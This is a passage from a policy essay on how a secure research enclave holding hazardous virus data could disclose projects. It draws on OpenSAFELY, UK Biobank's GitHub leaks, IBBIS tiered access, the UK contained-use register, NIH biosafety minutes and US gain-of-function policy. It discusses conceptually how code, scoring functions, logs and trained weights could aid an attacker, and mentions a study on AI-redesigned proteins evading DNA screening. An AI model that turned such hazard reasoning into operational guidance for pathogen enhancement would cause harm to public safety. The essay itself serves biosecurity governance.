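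Publishing code also helps other scientists check results. *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a project called REPEAT, which tried to reproduce 150 studies using the same health databases as the original teams. It closely reproduced most of them, but ten results were extreme outliers. In one case, the size of the reproduced patient group differed from the original by 26%, partly because the original team had not published the diagnostic codes they used to define a lung disease. Another group tried to reproduce 11 papers and found that the main obstacle was missing code.

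Such gaps are normal in medicine. Nab and colleagues cite an analysis that found that fewer than 0.5% of medical and health papers made their code available. OpenSAFELY can require its users to publish all their code because they write it outside the secure environment, using invented patient data. In an ordinary TRE, someone has to read every script before it leaves, in case a researcher has typed a patient's details into a comment.

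Published code often fails to run. When researchers tried to rerun R files from more than 2,000 studies in a Harvard archive, 74% of the files failed, and 56% still failed after some automatic repairs. OpenSAFELY reduces this problem by giving every user the same software. It cannot give outsiders the patient records, so they can read an analysis and test it on dummy data, but they need NHS England's approval to repeat it on the real records.

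Evidence is mixed on whether openness leads scientists to correct their mistakes. SORTEE's *Setting the record straight* (2023) is a researcher's account of an error that came to light because the data and code were public. The researcher was looking for a permanent job and found the correction painful, but felt they had already made the moral choice by publishing the files. However, *Error correction* cites a 2023 study by Berberi and Roche that found no relationship between journals' mandatory data policies and corrections. Its author co-wrote a reply to that study, arguing that scientists may find more errors before publication when they know others will see their files. If so, a count of published corrections would miss much of the benefit.

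### Patient data in public repositories

Researchers can also expose participants' data when they publish their code. UK Biobank first found participants' data in a public code repository in 2022, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. In October 2022, UK Biobank's *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories (e.g. GitHub)* warned researchers not to upload data on individual participants with their scripts. It allowed them to share the scripts themselves, which some journals required.

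The warning did not stop the problem, which UK Biobank says grew during 2025 as journals encouraged more researchers to use repositories. On 14 March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had repeatedly uploaded participants' data to GitHub by accident, and that UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal notices to have files removed. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 of the study's half a million participants. In April the privacy researcher Cynddl counted 110 notices aimed at 197 repositories belonging to 170 developers (*UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*). These counts do not show how many people's data anyone downloaded.

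UK Biobank accepts that the uploads happened but disputes how serious they were. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, Collins (2026) told participants that UK Biobank had no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will in 14 years of research, and denied that there had been a hack or a data breach. The files contained no names, but this protects participants less than it seems to if OpenSAFELY is right about how easily someone could recognise a person from a medical history. For example, a neighbour who knows the dates of two of a participant's operations might easily find her in the data.

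UK Biobank now requires training and can permanently ban careless researchers, and it has suspended access for a major American university. It also scans newly public repositories within 24 hours. The scan covers every past version of each file, because GitHub normally keeps a file's history after someone deletes it. OpenSAFELY also warns its users that deleted files remain in the history.

Researchers could upload patient records by mistake because they had the data and the code in the same place. OpenSAFELY users cannot do this because they do not have the records. In older OpenSAFELY projects, however, approved results went straight into the repository with the code. Before making one of these repositories public, staff must check it for results that NHS England has not cleared.

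An enclave could both keep its data away from the folders where scientists write code and scan published files for sequences or measurements copied from its datasets. Neither defence would deal with a hazard in the code itself, which a scientist might write entirely from her own knowledge.

### What an enclave's code would reveal

OpenSAFELY can publish its users' code because code written on dummy data contains nothing about a real patient. An enclave could not rely on the same argument, because dummy data would stop Dr B from copying a measurement out of D but not from writing down a good method for predicting T. The dummy table might also be informative, since its column headings would show what the laboratory had measured.

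How much the code would reveal depends on what it contains. A large part of most projects is generic software that loads files, draws graphs or runs standard statistical tests. Much of this is already public, and an attacker gains almost nothing from seeing that Dr B used it. The programs that run the enclave are similar. OpenSAFELY publishes its own, and an enclave that did the same would let outside specialists look for security flaws, though it would have to keep passwords and network details private.

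Choices about data and training are more sensitive. Dr B's code would show which parts of D she used, which she discarded, how she combined them and how long she trained the model. A reader without D could not repeat her work, but he would learn what sort of data he needed. If he already had similar data, he could avoid much of the trial and error. This is the template hazard, which was small in a single register entry.

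The code's history would also show Dr B's failed attempts. In the OpenSAFELY log for 8 June 2026, a request from a project on winter pressures in family medicine failed after completing eight of its 12 jobs. The same researcher ran 16 jobs successfully that afternoon, and a reader can look up what changed in between. In health research, this helps anyone who meets the same problem, but in Dr B's project it could show which approaches did not work and how she fixed them.

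Prompts and scoring functions can be even more revealing. A prompt is the input a user gives a model, such as a question or part of a sequence. A single prompt may show exactly what the user wants the model to produce. A scoring function is code that gives each candidate a number, so that a computer can search through many and keep the best.

Suppose a plant breeder announces that she wants a better tomato. Her scoring function might add two points for each gram of sugar, subtract one for each day the fruit takes to ripen and reject any plant that needs a greenhouse. Anyone who reads the function, and not just the announcement, learns what she means by "better" and how much sweetness she would give up for an earlier crop. A computer could also apply the function to a million plants without any understanding of tomatoes.

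Dr B says in her lay summary that T makes outbreaks harder to control. To write a scoring function for T, she would have to decide which measurable properties count towards it, how much weight each deserves and what to do when they conflict. These decisions take expertise that an attacker with his own model might lack. The problem remains even if the function is written for defence, because a vaccine designer who wants to penalise a dangerous property has to define it as exactly as someone who wants to increase it.

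The function would be less useful to an outsider if one of its terms were a prediction from a model that never leaves the enclave, because the outsider could not calculate the score without that model. A high score would also be only a prediction, which might be wrong, and the outsider would still need the laboratory skill to test it.

Trained weights are the most hazardous item, because someone who has them can use the model's abilities without understanding how Dr B produced them. OpenSAFELY offers no precedent for publishing weights, because its *Permitted Methods Policy* rules out neural networks, large language models and generative AI unless a user gets exceptional permission. The policy also excludes several simpler machine learning methods. The platform lacks the money for the computing power these methods need, and its team said in 2024 that nobody had solved some of the privacy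 problems in checking such outputs.

Other TREs have the same difficulty. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* argues that models carry a different type of disclosure risk from ordinary tables, and that checking them is still specialist work. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guide for people who check outputs, warns that nobody controls how a model is used once it has left the TRE. Both mainly concern whether someone could recover personal data from a model. An enclave would also have to consider whether a model might be dangerous even if it had memorised none of its training data.

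### What the log would reveal without the code

An enclave could avoid most of the hazards above by publishing its job log but keeping the code private, though the log has some hazards of its own. Two researchers on the winter pressures project made at least eight requests between 8 and 16 June. A similar burst from Dr B after a quiet year could suggest that she had found something, particularly if a string of failures ended in a success. The log would also show when she was at work and which of her jobs had failed, so someone who wanted her password could send her a phishing email about a job that had failed that morning.

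A record of this kind is still worth having, because it could show whether a researcher kept to the approved plan. Reviewers might approve Dr B's plan to train a model that recognises T, and she might then use the model to search for sequences with more of T. Her register entry would be the same either way, but someone who read her code could tell the difference. That difference matters far more here than a stray diagnosis does in a study of neurosurgery. Carter and Butchello make a related point about finished tools when they call managed access a foundation for overseeing how people use them.

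Virologists and programmers with permission to see the code could make the same comparison instead of the public, and they would be better at it than most patients or journalists.

### Controlled access to code

The Oxford researchers James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink have looked for ways to keep the scientific benefits of openness in this field. Smith teaches open science, and Sandbrink studied how people could misuse biological research. In *Written Evidence Submitted by Dr James Andrew Smith and Jonas Sandbrink*, they told Parliament that they expected others to recommend open science as a way to make research more reproducible. In a 2022 paper, they used the example of viral engineering to argue that open code, data and materials could increase the risk that someone releases an enhanced pathogen.

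For the small part of research that is dangerous, they proposed restricting sharing rather than ending it. Data and code could both be kept in repositories that only approved people can open, or accessed through APIs. A scientist could still check a result, but would have to identify herself first.

Sharing code only with approved users would do less harm in an enclave than elsewhere. Nobody can rerun Dr B's analysis without access to D, so only approved users can reproduce her results, and limiting the code to them would exclude few potential replicators. However, the enclave would lose outsiders who might have spotted a mistake by reading the code, and scientists elsewhere could not reuse the harmless parts. The enclave could reduce the second loss by publishing the generic software separately.

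Smith and Sandbrink, like Esvelt, saw an opportunity in preregistration. A journal editor who notices a hazard after the preprint is online may be too late to contain it, but reviewers can assess a preregistered plan before the experiment takes place.

A biosecurity reviewer would need to read Dr B's plan before she posted it on a public website. If the reviewer read it a week later, Dr B would have published a more detailed version of her register entry before anyone had checked it. An enclave could easily arrange the earlier review, because applicants have to submit their plans anyway.

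### The IBBIS arrangement

A scheme of this kind now exists for one study. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* on whether people could use AI to redesign hazardous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software would miss them. Other scientists needed the details to check the findings and improve the software, but the same details could have helped someone evade it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team put the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, in charge of access to the details.

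Any researcher can apply to IBBIS for access by stating their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request and is supposed to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Microsoft and IBBIS sorted the data and code into tiers by hazard. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, the next contains sensitive technical data, and the highest contains what Microsoft calls "critical software pipelines", the programs that carry out the work from start to finish, so they evidently thought some of the code was more dangerous than the data.

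This avoids the worst feature of the botulinum case, in which other laboratories had trouble getting the material they needed to check a claim. Anyone who reads the *Science* paper can find out that restricted material exists and whom to ask for it. IBBIS is also close to the third party that Keim suggested should hold such data, although it built the system with the team whose work it guards.

Microsoft's outline of the procedure covers who can apply and who decides, but does not mention a public list of the people IBBIS approves. A good argument against publishing one is that thieves could use it to find people who might have a copy of hazardous code, and a scientist's laptop may be easier to break into than IBBIS's systems. IBBIS could instead publish how many requests it receives and approves from each country, which would let outsiders check for bias without learning any names.

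## Disclosure rules that already cover pathogen research

Laboratories that modify dangerous pathogens already have to publish much of what an enclave's operators might want to keep secret. Britain has a public register of work with genetically modified organisms, and American universities post the minutes of the committees that review such work. A US executive order of May 2025 called for public reporting of the riskiest experiments unless it would compromise national security. All of Us, the American health research programme that supporters of tiered access cite as a precedent, requires its users to describe every study publicly.

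| Regime | What the public can see | What stays private | Legal basis | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British register of contained use | Organisation, place, purpose, type of organism, containment and foreseeable harm | Staff names, agreed commercial secrets, and anything a minister excludes for national security | Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 | The regulator closed an earlier version in 2001 and reopened it without work on certain pathogens |
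| American biosafety committee minutes | Investigators, organisms, planned changes, risks, votes and accidents | Trade secrets and details that would directly compromise security | NIH Guidelines and a notice of March 2025 | In August 2026 NIH proposed stricter rules |
| American reporting of dangerous gain-of-function research | Not yet settled | Anything that would compromise national security | Executive Order 14292 | A July 2026 policy banned federal funding for such work |
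| All of Us | A description of each study | Records of individual volunteers | 21st Century Cures Act | By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed agreements to use the data |

### The British register

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), runs the register with government ministers. The register covers "contained use", meaning work with modified organisms behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment.

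Suppose Dr B's university wants to modify a virus from family F in its own laboratory, not just train a model on data about it. The university must notify HSE of the building it will use and of any project that poses some risk to people or the environment. According to HSE's *The Public Register*, entries include the nature of the work, its purpose and the characteristics of the organisms. HSE must add a notification to the register within 14 days of receiving it, whereas the health standard allows a three-month delay. The entry stays on the register until ten years after the work ends.

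The law also prevents the university from keeping certain facts about its work on a modified microbe confidential. *Duties and Powers of the Competent Authority*, the part of the 2014 regulations that governs the register, lists these as the university's name and address, the location of the work, the microbe's general characteristics, the risk class, the containment measures and an assessment of the likely effects, especially any harm to people or the environment. Someone who lives next to the laboratory would want to know all of this. But the assessment of harmful effects is also the part of Dr B's enclave entry that caused the most concern, because it explains why T is dangerous.

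The university can ask to keep other details private, but the information must fall under one of the exceptions in the law on access to environmental information, and the authority must agree to withhold it. HSE's *How do I notify?* tells applicants to put the confidential details in a separate section of the form and write a more general answer for the public section, which must still give some idea of the purpose. They should not start work until the authority has ruled on the claim, so a university that claims confidentiality out of habit risks delaying its project.

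The register lists institutions but not staff. It also omits the full risk assessment, but anyone can request it from HSE's office in Bootle. HSE suggests that applicants with confidential information supply a second version of the assessment that it can release.

The public may comment on work in the two highest risk classes within 30 days of HSE acknowledging the notification. If HSE acknowledged a notification at once and took the full 14 days to publish it, readers would still have 16 days to comment. Few health registers give outsiders a formal chance to influence a decision, and providing that chance is a good reason to publish early.

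### The exclusion of dangerous pathogens

In *Genetically modified organisms (contained use) Regulations*, its guidance on the earlier, 2000 version of the law, HSE accepted that publishing some details could endanger "public security". Its examples concerned protesters, particularly animal rights activists who might threaten people or property. In some cases a university could leave out that a building housed animals, but it still had to give the level of containment. HSE expected only a few centres, mainly those working for governments, to claim that details should be withheld for reasons of national defence or international relations, and said such claims were likely to succeed if properly made.

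After the attacks of 11 September 2001, HSE closed the whole register to the public. Dr Whitehead, the minister responsible, told MPs in January 2002 that it had done so "because of the security risk" (Hansard, 2002). While the register was closed, HSE answered enquiries case by case. Whitehead had just signed an amendment that let ministers exclude information in the interests of national security, and he asked for regular reviews to keep exclusions to a minimum.

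The register reopened on 11 February. Whitehead explained in a second answer in Hansard (2002) that he had directed HSE to withhold the location and nature of all work on the pathogens and toxins named in Schedule 5 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. This affected only a few sites and projects. The register still listed the excluded pathogens and toxins, so readers knew which subjects were missing.

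Withholding every project on a pathogen is a better design than removing projects one at a time. If HSE withheld three projects on a pathogen and published a fourth, a reader might guess that the missing three were the important ones. When HSE withholds them all, a reader can't tell from a missing entry whether a particular project exists, or whether anyone in Britain studies the pathogen. The list of exclusions also adds little attention hazard, because Parliament had already published the names in an Act.

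The exclusion had a limited effect because people could inspect the register before September 2001, and the minister could not take back any notes they had made. A reader could also look for British papers on the same pathogens. The direction therefore protected new projects, and facts that scientists seldom publish, better than it hid which universities had long worked on a pathogen.

Whitehead called the exclusion temporary and said officials would review it every year. The 2014 regulations still include the power to exclude information. HSE's page on the register, last updated in December 2024, still notes that "a limited number" of contained uses have been removed for national security, but does not give the number.

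*The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* now let the Secretary of State, a government minister, direct the authority to keep specific information or a whole category off the register, or to refer certain kinds of information for a decision. Anyone can also write to the minister to argue that an item should be left off, and it then stays off until the minister decides to include it. This power overrides the list of facts that a university may not keep confidential, so even the location and the foreseeable harm can be withheld from the public.

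The minister makes the final decision, not the university or HSE, which reduces the risk that a laboratory will call a project dangerous because it is embarrassing. But the minister does not have to consult a scientist or a member of the public, and has no deadline for answering a request. Information may stay off the register only "if and so long as" the minister believes including it would harm national security, yet the regulation does not require the annual reviews that Whitehead promised.

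An enclave would also find it harder to write the list. Pathogens have recognised names, whereas the hazard in an enclave may come from a particular combination of data, trait and method. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) argues that nobody can reliably pick out in advance the few data points that would let a model make a dangerous prediction. If that is right, an enclave would have to exclude broad categories, such as every project that uses BDL-4 data, and would lose many harmless entries along with the hazardous ones.

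### The minutes of American biosafety committees

The American system reveals more about each project, including the scientists' names. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines on engineered genetic material, which date from 1976, require every institution they cover to have an institutional biosafety committee review the research. The committee usually includes biologists, a safety officer and people from outside the institution.

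The public could already ask for a biosafety committee's minutes. In March, NIH (2025) announced that institutions should post minutes online for every meeting from 1 June, as soon as the committee had approved them and any permitted redactions were made. NIH also began to publish the names and roles of all members of registered committees, along with contact details for each chair and safety officer.

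If Dr B proposed to modify a virus at an American university, the biosafety committee's minutes would name her and the virus. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) also recommends recording the organism's notable characteristics (such as virulence), the source of any genetic sequences, the planned changes and the types of experiment. The committee should also record the risks it identified, the precautions it required, its reasons, the number of votes on each side and any accidents.

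Biosafety minutes let a reader judge the reviewers as well as the research. They can show that a committee worried about needle injuries, asked for more training and approved the project on condition that an inspector checked the equipment. An approval date in a health register shows only that a committee approved the project. Whitehead's register didn't include comparable detail on how reviewers reached a decision, and the minimum health standard doesn't either.

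The same details make the minutes more hazardous than an ordinary register entry. Dr B's fictional entry named a trait and a virus family but did not say what she would change. A reader of biosafety minutes may learn the goal and the general approach, often before the researcher has published anything. But the minutes have no lay summary, and NIH's sample project descriptions are full of technical terms, so a reader with no training in biology would struggle to see which project mattered.

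Compiling the minutes also takes more work than downloading a register, because each institution posts its own and NIH counts thousands of committees. The extra work gives some protection against a casual reader who wants to rank research topics by the number of laboratories studying them. It gives much less protection against someone whose software can visit every website and extract the names of the organisms. It is equally inconvenient for a journalist or a worried neighbour who wants to compare institutions.

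### What institutions may redact

NIH lets institutions redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would "directly compromise institutional or national security". They may not redact information that is widely available elsewhere, for example on a university website, in a grants database or in a scientist's papers. This limit holds even for information about select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most tightly. Institutions also may not redact the names of investigators or committee members, whatever the subject.

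The rule about public information is similar to the marginal hazard test, and the person making the redactions can apply it without estimating the chance of a pandemic.

However, the rule does not account for the way minutes gather scattered facts in one place, or for the attention a committee's discussion may draw to a fact that is already public. An institution could argue that such a discussion would directly compromise security, but its argument would have to be about the discussion, not the virus's name.

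Before NIH issued its 2025 guidance, some institutions were more secretive. New York Medical College (NYMC, 2021) told staff to remove any indication of whether or where select agent work was under way. Virginia Tech's *Policy on Minutes Accessibility* (2011), which its biosafety committee approved again in 2022, restricted access to information about the possession, storage and location of select agents, and to specific details of animal experiments. Under the NIH guidance, neither institution could remove the name of a select agent if its scientists had already published papers about working with it.

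NIH treats location more cautiously than names. It asks for the general location of the institution so that local communities can understand what research goes on nearby, but it accepts that the address of a specific facility may be sensitive. This is a sensible compromise for a laboratory, because it lets neighbours know which town the laboratory is in without helping a burglar find the building. An enclave has less to gain from it, because its users can work from anywhere and an outsider who wanted to steal a login would care more about the user's name than the computer's address.

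British and American officials have therefore made opposite choices about naming scientists. HSE publishes the organisation but keeps the scientists' personal details off the register, while NIH considers the public entitled to see the investigator's name. NIH's approach makes it easier to hold a scientist responsible and to spot conflicts of interest, but it also lets a recruiter or harasser identify the scientist. The June 2026 minutes of NIH's own committee list the nine members present, most with their expertise or role, and nine guests (NIH, 2026).

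### The proposed changes to the minutes

In August 2026, NIH proposed a biosafety policy to replace its existing Guidelines (NIH, 2026). The proposal is open for comment until 19 October, and the agency plans to publish the final version in the autumn (NIH, *Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, 2026). Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of pathogen research, had urged the agency to make transparency central to the new policy and to have the policy written into law (NIH, *Biosafety Now Summary*, 2026).

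The draft would keep the main limits on redaction but give institutions less freedom over format. Institutions can currently record their meetings in any format that covers the necessary points, but NIH (2026) would make its template for minutes compulsory. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) also mentions a compulsory template for reporting accidents. Standard headings would help the public compare committees, but they would also make it easier for a program to extract the same field from thousands of documents, which is the drawback of a machine-readable health register.

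Institutions would have to post the minutes on their own websites, even if an outside company ran the committee. They should also write down their redaction criteria in advance, which the current guidance only recommends. That would make it harder to invent a security reason for redacting the minutes of an awkward meeting, although the institution would still apply the criteria to its own minutes. An enclave with the same arrangement would need an outsider to check the redactions, because the people who wrote the entries would have an interest in what they removed.

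The draft adds one protection for committee members by letting institutions remove their home addresses and telephone numbers, but their names would remain.

### The executive order on gain-of-function research

Executive Order 14292 aimed to stop federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to make the remaining work more visible. It requires public reporting without harm to national security, which is close to what an enclave would need to achieve, so how officials carry this out could become a useful precedent. So far they have done much more about the funding than about the reporting.

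NIH issued its first notice on the order in May 2025 and another in June about terminating or suspending research, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The government-wide policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, and NIH announced it on 28 July. Its premise is that some research is too risky to carry out anywhere, whatever the benefits.

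Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) describes a policy that bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls into this category if it could seriously harm society and aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of several outcomes, such as making an organism more harmful or harder to treat. A project that might meet this definition can receive federal funding only after its institution and the government have weighed the risks and benefits and an independent body has reviewed the project.

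The policy replaces several older systems, including a 2024 policy and the federal review of enhanced pandemic pathogens, known as P3CO. Those systems relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The new policy can apply to any organism if the possible consequences are bad enough, so institutions have to assess all their life sciences research. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

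NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* promises "transparency measures" along with enforcement and new reporting requirements. However, a duty to report to a funder does not by itself require publication. Agencies have up to 120 days to issue guidance, and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the policy's effective date. As of early October, public reporting under the policy has therefore not begun, and much may depend on the guidance.

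If the government does publish a list of projects, the list might consist largely of borderline ones, because work that clearly meets the definition should no longer receive federal money under the funding ban. Reviewers would have thought these projects risky enough to examine closely but safe enough to allow, so an attacker could use the list as a guide to what experts find almost too dangerous. A list of projects that the government had stopped would be worse, because a published refusal can reveal more than an approval.

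The government could also account for its decisions without publishing a list of projects. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies use objective, transparent criteria to decide whether a project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. If the criteria were public, scientists could predict how a reviewer would treat their projects, and critics could argue that the threshold was too high or too low.

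Detailed criteria might draw attention to certain kinds of experiment, but the general ones are already well known. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, counts seven categories of dangerous research in the policy and traces most of them to the Fink Report, an American study from 2004. Most have therefore been public for more than 20 years, and an attacker would learn little from the headings. Public criteria cannot show whether reviewers applied them properly, so somebody also has to examine real decisions.

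Some infectious disease and biosafety experts told *Infection Control Today* that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy is not meant to impede scientists' ability to conduct or publish research. The policy therefore mainly controls which experiments take place, and scientists can still publish the results of those it allows.

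### Requests for unpublished records

An enclave might have to release parts of its project list even if it published no register. In Britain, notifications to HSE are subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and HSE warns applicants that it may disclose what they submit unless there is a valid reason not to. A public body that ran an enclave could expect freedom of information requests for its project list, and would need a more specific reason to refuse them than a general preference for discretion.

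HSE's guidance from 2000 shows how a regulator can handle such claims. It presumes that the public may see everything, and the applicant has to justify each exception. Possible grounds include defence, international relations, public security, legal proceedings, commercial confidentiality and unfinished documents. HSE warned that it would examine claims critically.

For a commercial secret, HSE asked whether the information would be useful to a competitor who could not get it elsewhere, and whether its release would harm the business. An enclave could ask nearly the same questions about an attacker, but the second would be harder to answer. A company can often point to a patent or contract it might lose, while the enclave would have to argue from a small chance of a very large harm.

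Inconsistent answers to information requests can also reveal that an entry has been withheld. If staff refuse to discuss some projects for security reasons but answer other requests by saying that no such project exists, someone who asks about 20 topics could work out which ones the enclave is hiding. The British exclusion by category could prevent this, because staff could give the same answer to every question about a listed pathogen, whether or not they had a project to hide.

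In the United States, disclosure duties can depend on who runs the enclave. Virginia Tech, a state university, based its redactions on exemptions in Virginia's public records law. Another state may exempt different information, so two universities that took part in the same enclave project could have different duties to disclose it. An enclave with users in several states would have to assume that the state with the most open rules might release its description of the work.

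### Research that uses only data

Most of these rules were written for laboratories. Dr B has to tell HSE if she modifies a virus, but not if she only trains a model on measurements of one, because a model contains no organism. The new American policy doesn't restrict most such work either. As Wain-Hobson reads it, the policy covers computer-based research if it leads to a biological agent that would or might meet the definition. The policy permits purely computational work unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

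Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments involving both AI and biology, including research done entirely on computers. The group could eventually recommend disclosure rules for enclaves, but monitoring alone does not create any.

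All of Us is closer to an enclave, since it works like a TRE and lets users train a model there but not take it out. For each new study, users must create a separate workspace and write a public description of the research. According to the National Academies committee, the programme requires this to comply with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

All of Us checks users' credentials, training and institutions once and doesn't require a committee to approve each study in advance, whereas an older NIH database reviews every request for data. The public description is therefore one of the few ways for an outsider to notice a bad All of Us study. A BDL-3 enclave would probably approve each use of its data, so it would depend less on the public to catch mistakes.

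American rules on sharing data have long taken biological risks into account, though not in much detail. From 2003, scientists with large NIH grants had to plan how they would share their data but could seek an exemption on biosafety or national security grounds. NIH's later policies on genetic data mainly protected patients' privacy, and they offer little guidance on virus datasets that contain no patient data but could help someone cause harm. Private companies have no duty to deposit their data in national collections.

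An enclave that held only data and models could therefore fall outside the disclosure rules for laboratories, even if its projects involved the same pathogens. Its funder could close this gap without a new law by requiring some form of public reporting as a condition of funding.

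## Registers that publish part of each entry, or publish it late

HSE and NIH both publish most of a record and hold back the rest. An enclave could go further by removing fields from an entry, making them vaguer or publishing them late. In *Deep Secrecy*, a study of government secrets, Pozen (2010) argues that there are many more options between full disclosure and complete secrecy than people commonly realise. An enclave can use these options only if the details an attacker wants differ from those that everyone else needs.

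### Dr B's entry at five levels

The table begins with Dr B's full entry and removes more from it in each row.

| Version | What a reader sees | Purposes it still serves | Hazards that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full entry | University A, Dr B, predicting trait T in virus family F, dataset D, lay summary, BDL-3, 3 March | All of them | All of them |
| No names | Predicting T in F, dataset D, lay summary, BDL-3, 3 March | Explaining the work, spotting a reckless topic, some coordination | Attention to T, and the signal that reviewers approved the project |
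| Broad category | Work on a dangerous trait of a human virus, BDL-3, 3 March | A rough explanation | A date that someone could match to a grant |
| Placeholder | Project 117, BDL-3, 3 March | Proof that the project exists | The date, and a hint that the topic is sensitive |
| Total | One of 41 approved projects | A sense of how much work the enclave does | Changes between one total and the next |

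Britain already publishes descriptions of sensitive research without names. The Home Office, which licenses experiments on animals, releases a plain-language summary of each project it approves. The summary covers the aims, the expected benefits, the species and number of animals, and the harm they are likely to suffer, but leaves out the scientists and the laboratory. Readers can debate whether an experiment is worthwhile without hostile activists learning where it takes place. However, readers also can't tell whether several troubling projects belong to the same laboratory.

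Dr B would get the same protection from strangers until someone noticed that University A employs the country's only specialist in F. The attention hazard would hardly change, because an attacker looking for ideas is interested in T and doesn't much care who is studying it. Applicants would also lose their evidence of favouritism, unless the enclave separately published how many approvals went to each type of institution.

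Describing the topic only in general terms addresses the attention hazard directly. The enclave could take its wording from the published tiers. Bloomfield and colleagues define BDL-3 by a short list of traits in viruses from families likely to infect humans. If the enclave described Dr B's project only as work on one of those traits, readers would learn nothing about her topic beyond what is in the tier. The enclave would also have to omit the lay summary, which explains what makes T dangerous, and the name of dataset D if a catalogue links D to F. People could still debate whether anyone should train models on such traits, but they couldn't tell Dr B's project from a more reckless one in the same category, and a virologist with the same idea wouldn't know to call her.

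Once the topic is vague, putting University A back in the entry would show outsiders which institutions get access, but it could also reveal the topic. A reader could look up the university's virologists, find Dr B's staff page and work out what her project is probably about. In a small field, readers can infer the topic from the institution as easily as they can infer the scientist from the topic, so the enclave can safely be precise about either the institution or the topic, but not both.

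A placeholder entry has a precedent in Sweden. Pozen writes that Swedish government departments list the documents they act on, except internal working drafts, in an official register. They may refuse to release a document, but outsiders know that it exists, and officials would find it harder to make it disappear. Similarly, a placeholder entry could let a journalist ask the enclave why project 117 was still closed after four years.

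Even an entry that gives only a project's number and approval date could help someone identify the project. If the enclave had published project 116, approved on 1 March, and project 118, approved on 5 March, readers could infer from the number alone that project 117 was approved between those dates. They could then search for grants and press releases from the same week. Giving only the year and numbering projects in random order would make the search harder, but sequential numbers make a missing entry easier to notice.

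### Shallow and deep secrets

A project listed only as a placeholder is what political theorists call a shallow secret, and a project with no entry at all is a deep one. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the distinction in 1988, in a book about secrets in private law. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but not what anyone said, the secret is shallow. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is deep.

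Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two political scientists, applied the distinction between shallow and deep secrets to governments in 1996. Citizens who know that officials are withholding something can at least demand to see it, but with a deep secret they are at the officials' mercy. A placeholder makes Dr B's topic a shallow secret, whereas leaving her project out of a register that looked complete would make it a deep one.

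Pozen objects that depth is a matter of degree. He measures it by how many people know of a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. He also points out that hardly any secret is deep if described generally enough. Everyone knows that an enclave holds dangerous data, so in a sense no project there could surprise anyone. An enclave could therefore put one sentence about "sensitive research" on its website and claim to have kept no deep secrets. The placeholder is better because it tells the public about a particular project that they can ask about.

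Scheppele prefers shallow secrets mainly because people who know that a secret exists can decide whether to look for the answer. This helps citizens who have a right to know. It is also the weakness of a placeholder in an enclave's register, because an attacker can make the same decision. He learns from the placeholder for project 117 that there is something to find and roughly when it began.

A deep secret would avoid this, and it would work best against a lone attacker who would never think to look. But it would be hard to keep, because University A, the funder and Dr B's conference organisers would all have to leave her project out of their own records. A company could keep such a secret more easily, and withholding an entry is also most likely to help with a company's project.

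Pozen thinks deep secrets are very hard to justify in a democracy, partly because of Immanuel Kant's argument that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could not survive being made public. Officials value deep secrets because defending one in public would spoil it, so they never have to give anyone a reason. Deep secrets would also be a practical risk for the enclave. If a leak revealed one project missing from a supposedly complete register, readers would wonder how many others were missing and put little trust in the enclave's later assurances.

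### Thompson's test

In his argument about when a democracy may keep secrets, Thompson says that citizens cannot evaluate some policies because doing so would defeat the policies (quoted in Chinen, 2009, *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*). For instance, if a town wants surprise inspections of its restaurants, residents can't check next week's schedule without warning the cooks.

This conflict is within democracy, rather than between democracy and something else, such as safety. The residents chose surprise inspections, which require secrecy, but they also need openness to know whether the inspectors are doing their job. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) develops Thompson's claim that some of the best reasons for secrecy also support openness.

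Thompson's solution is to separate the policy from its details. The residents can publicly debate the policy of surprise inspections while the schedule stays secret, and read the inspectors' reports afterwards. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar quotes Gutmann and Thompson's joint version of this test, under which officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding details. Citizens must be able to judge the policy before it takes effect and examine the details after officials have carried it out.

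A placeholder for project 117 meets one part of Thompson's test, because anyone can see that the enclave has withheld something. For it to meet the rest, the enclave would need to publish a rule that says which projects get placeholders and why, give people outside the enclave a chance to challenge the rule before it took effect, and eventually open the entry. A permanent placeholder fails the test, however good the reason for creating it, because the public never gets to review the details.

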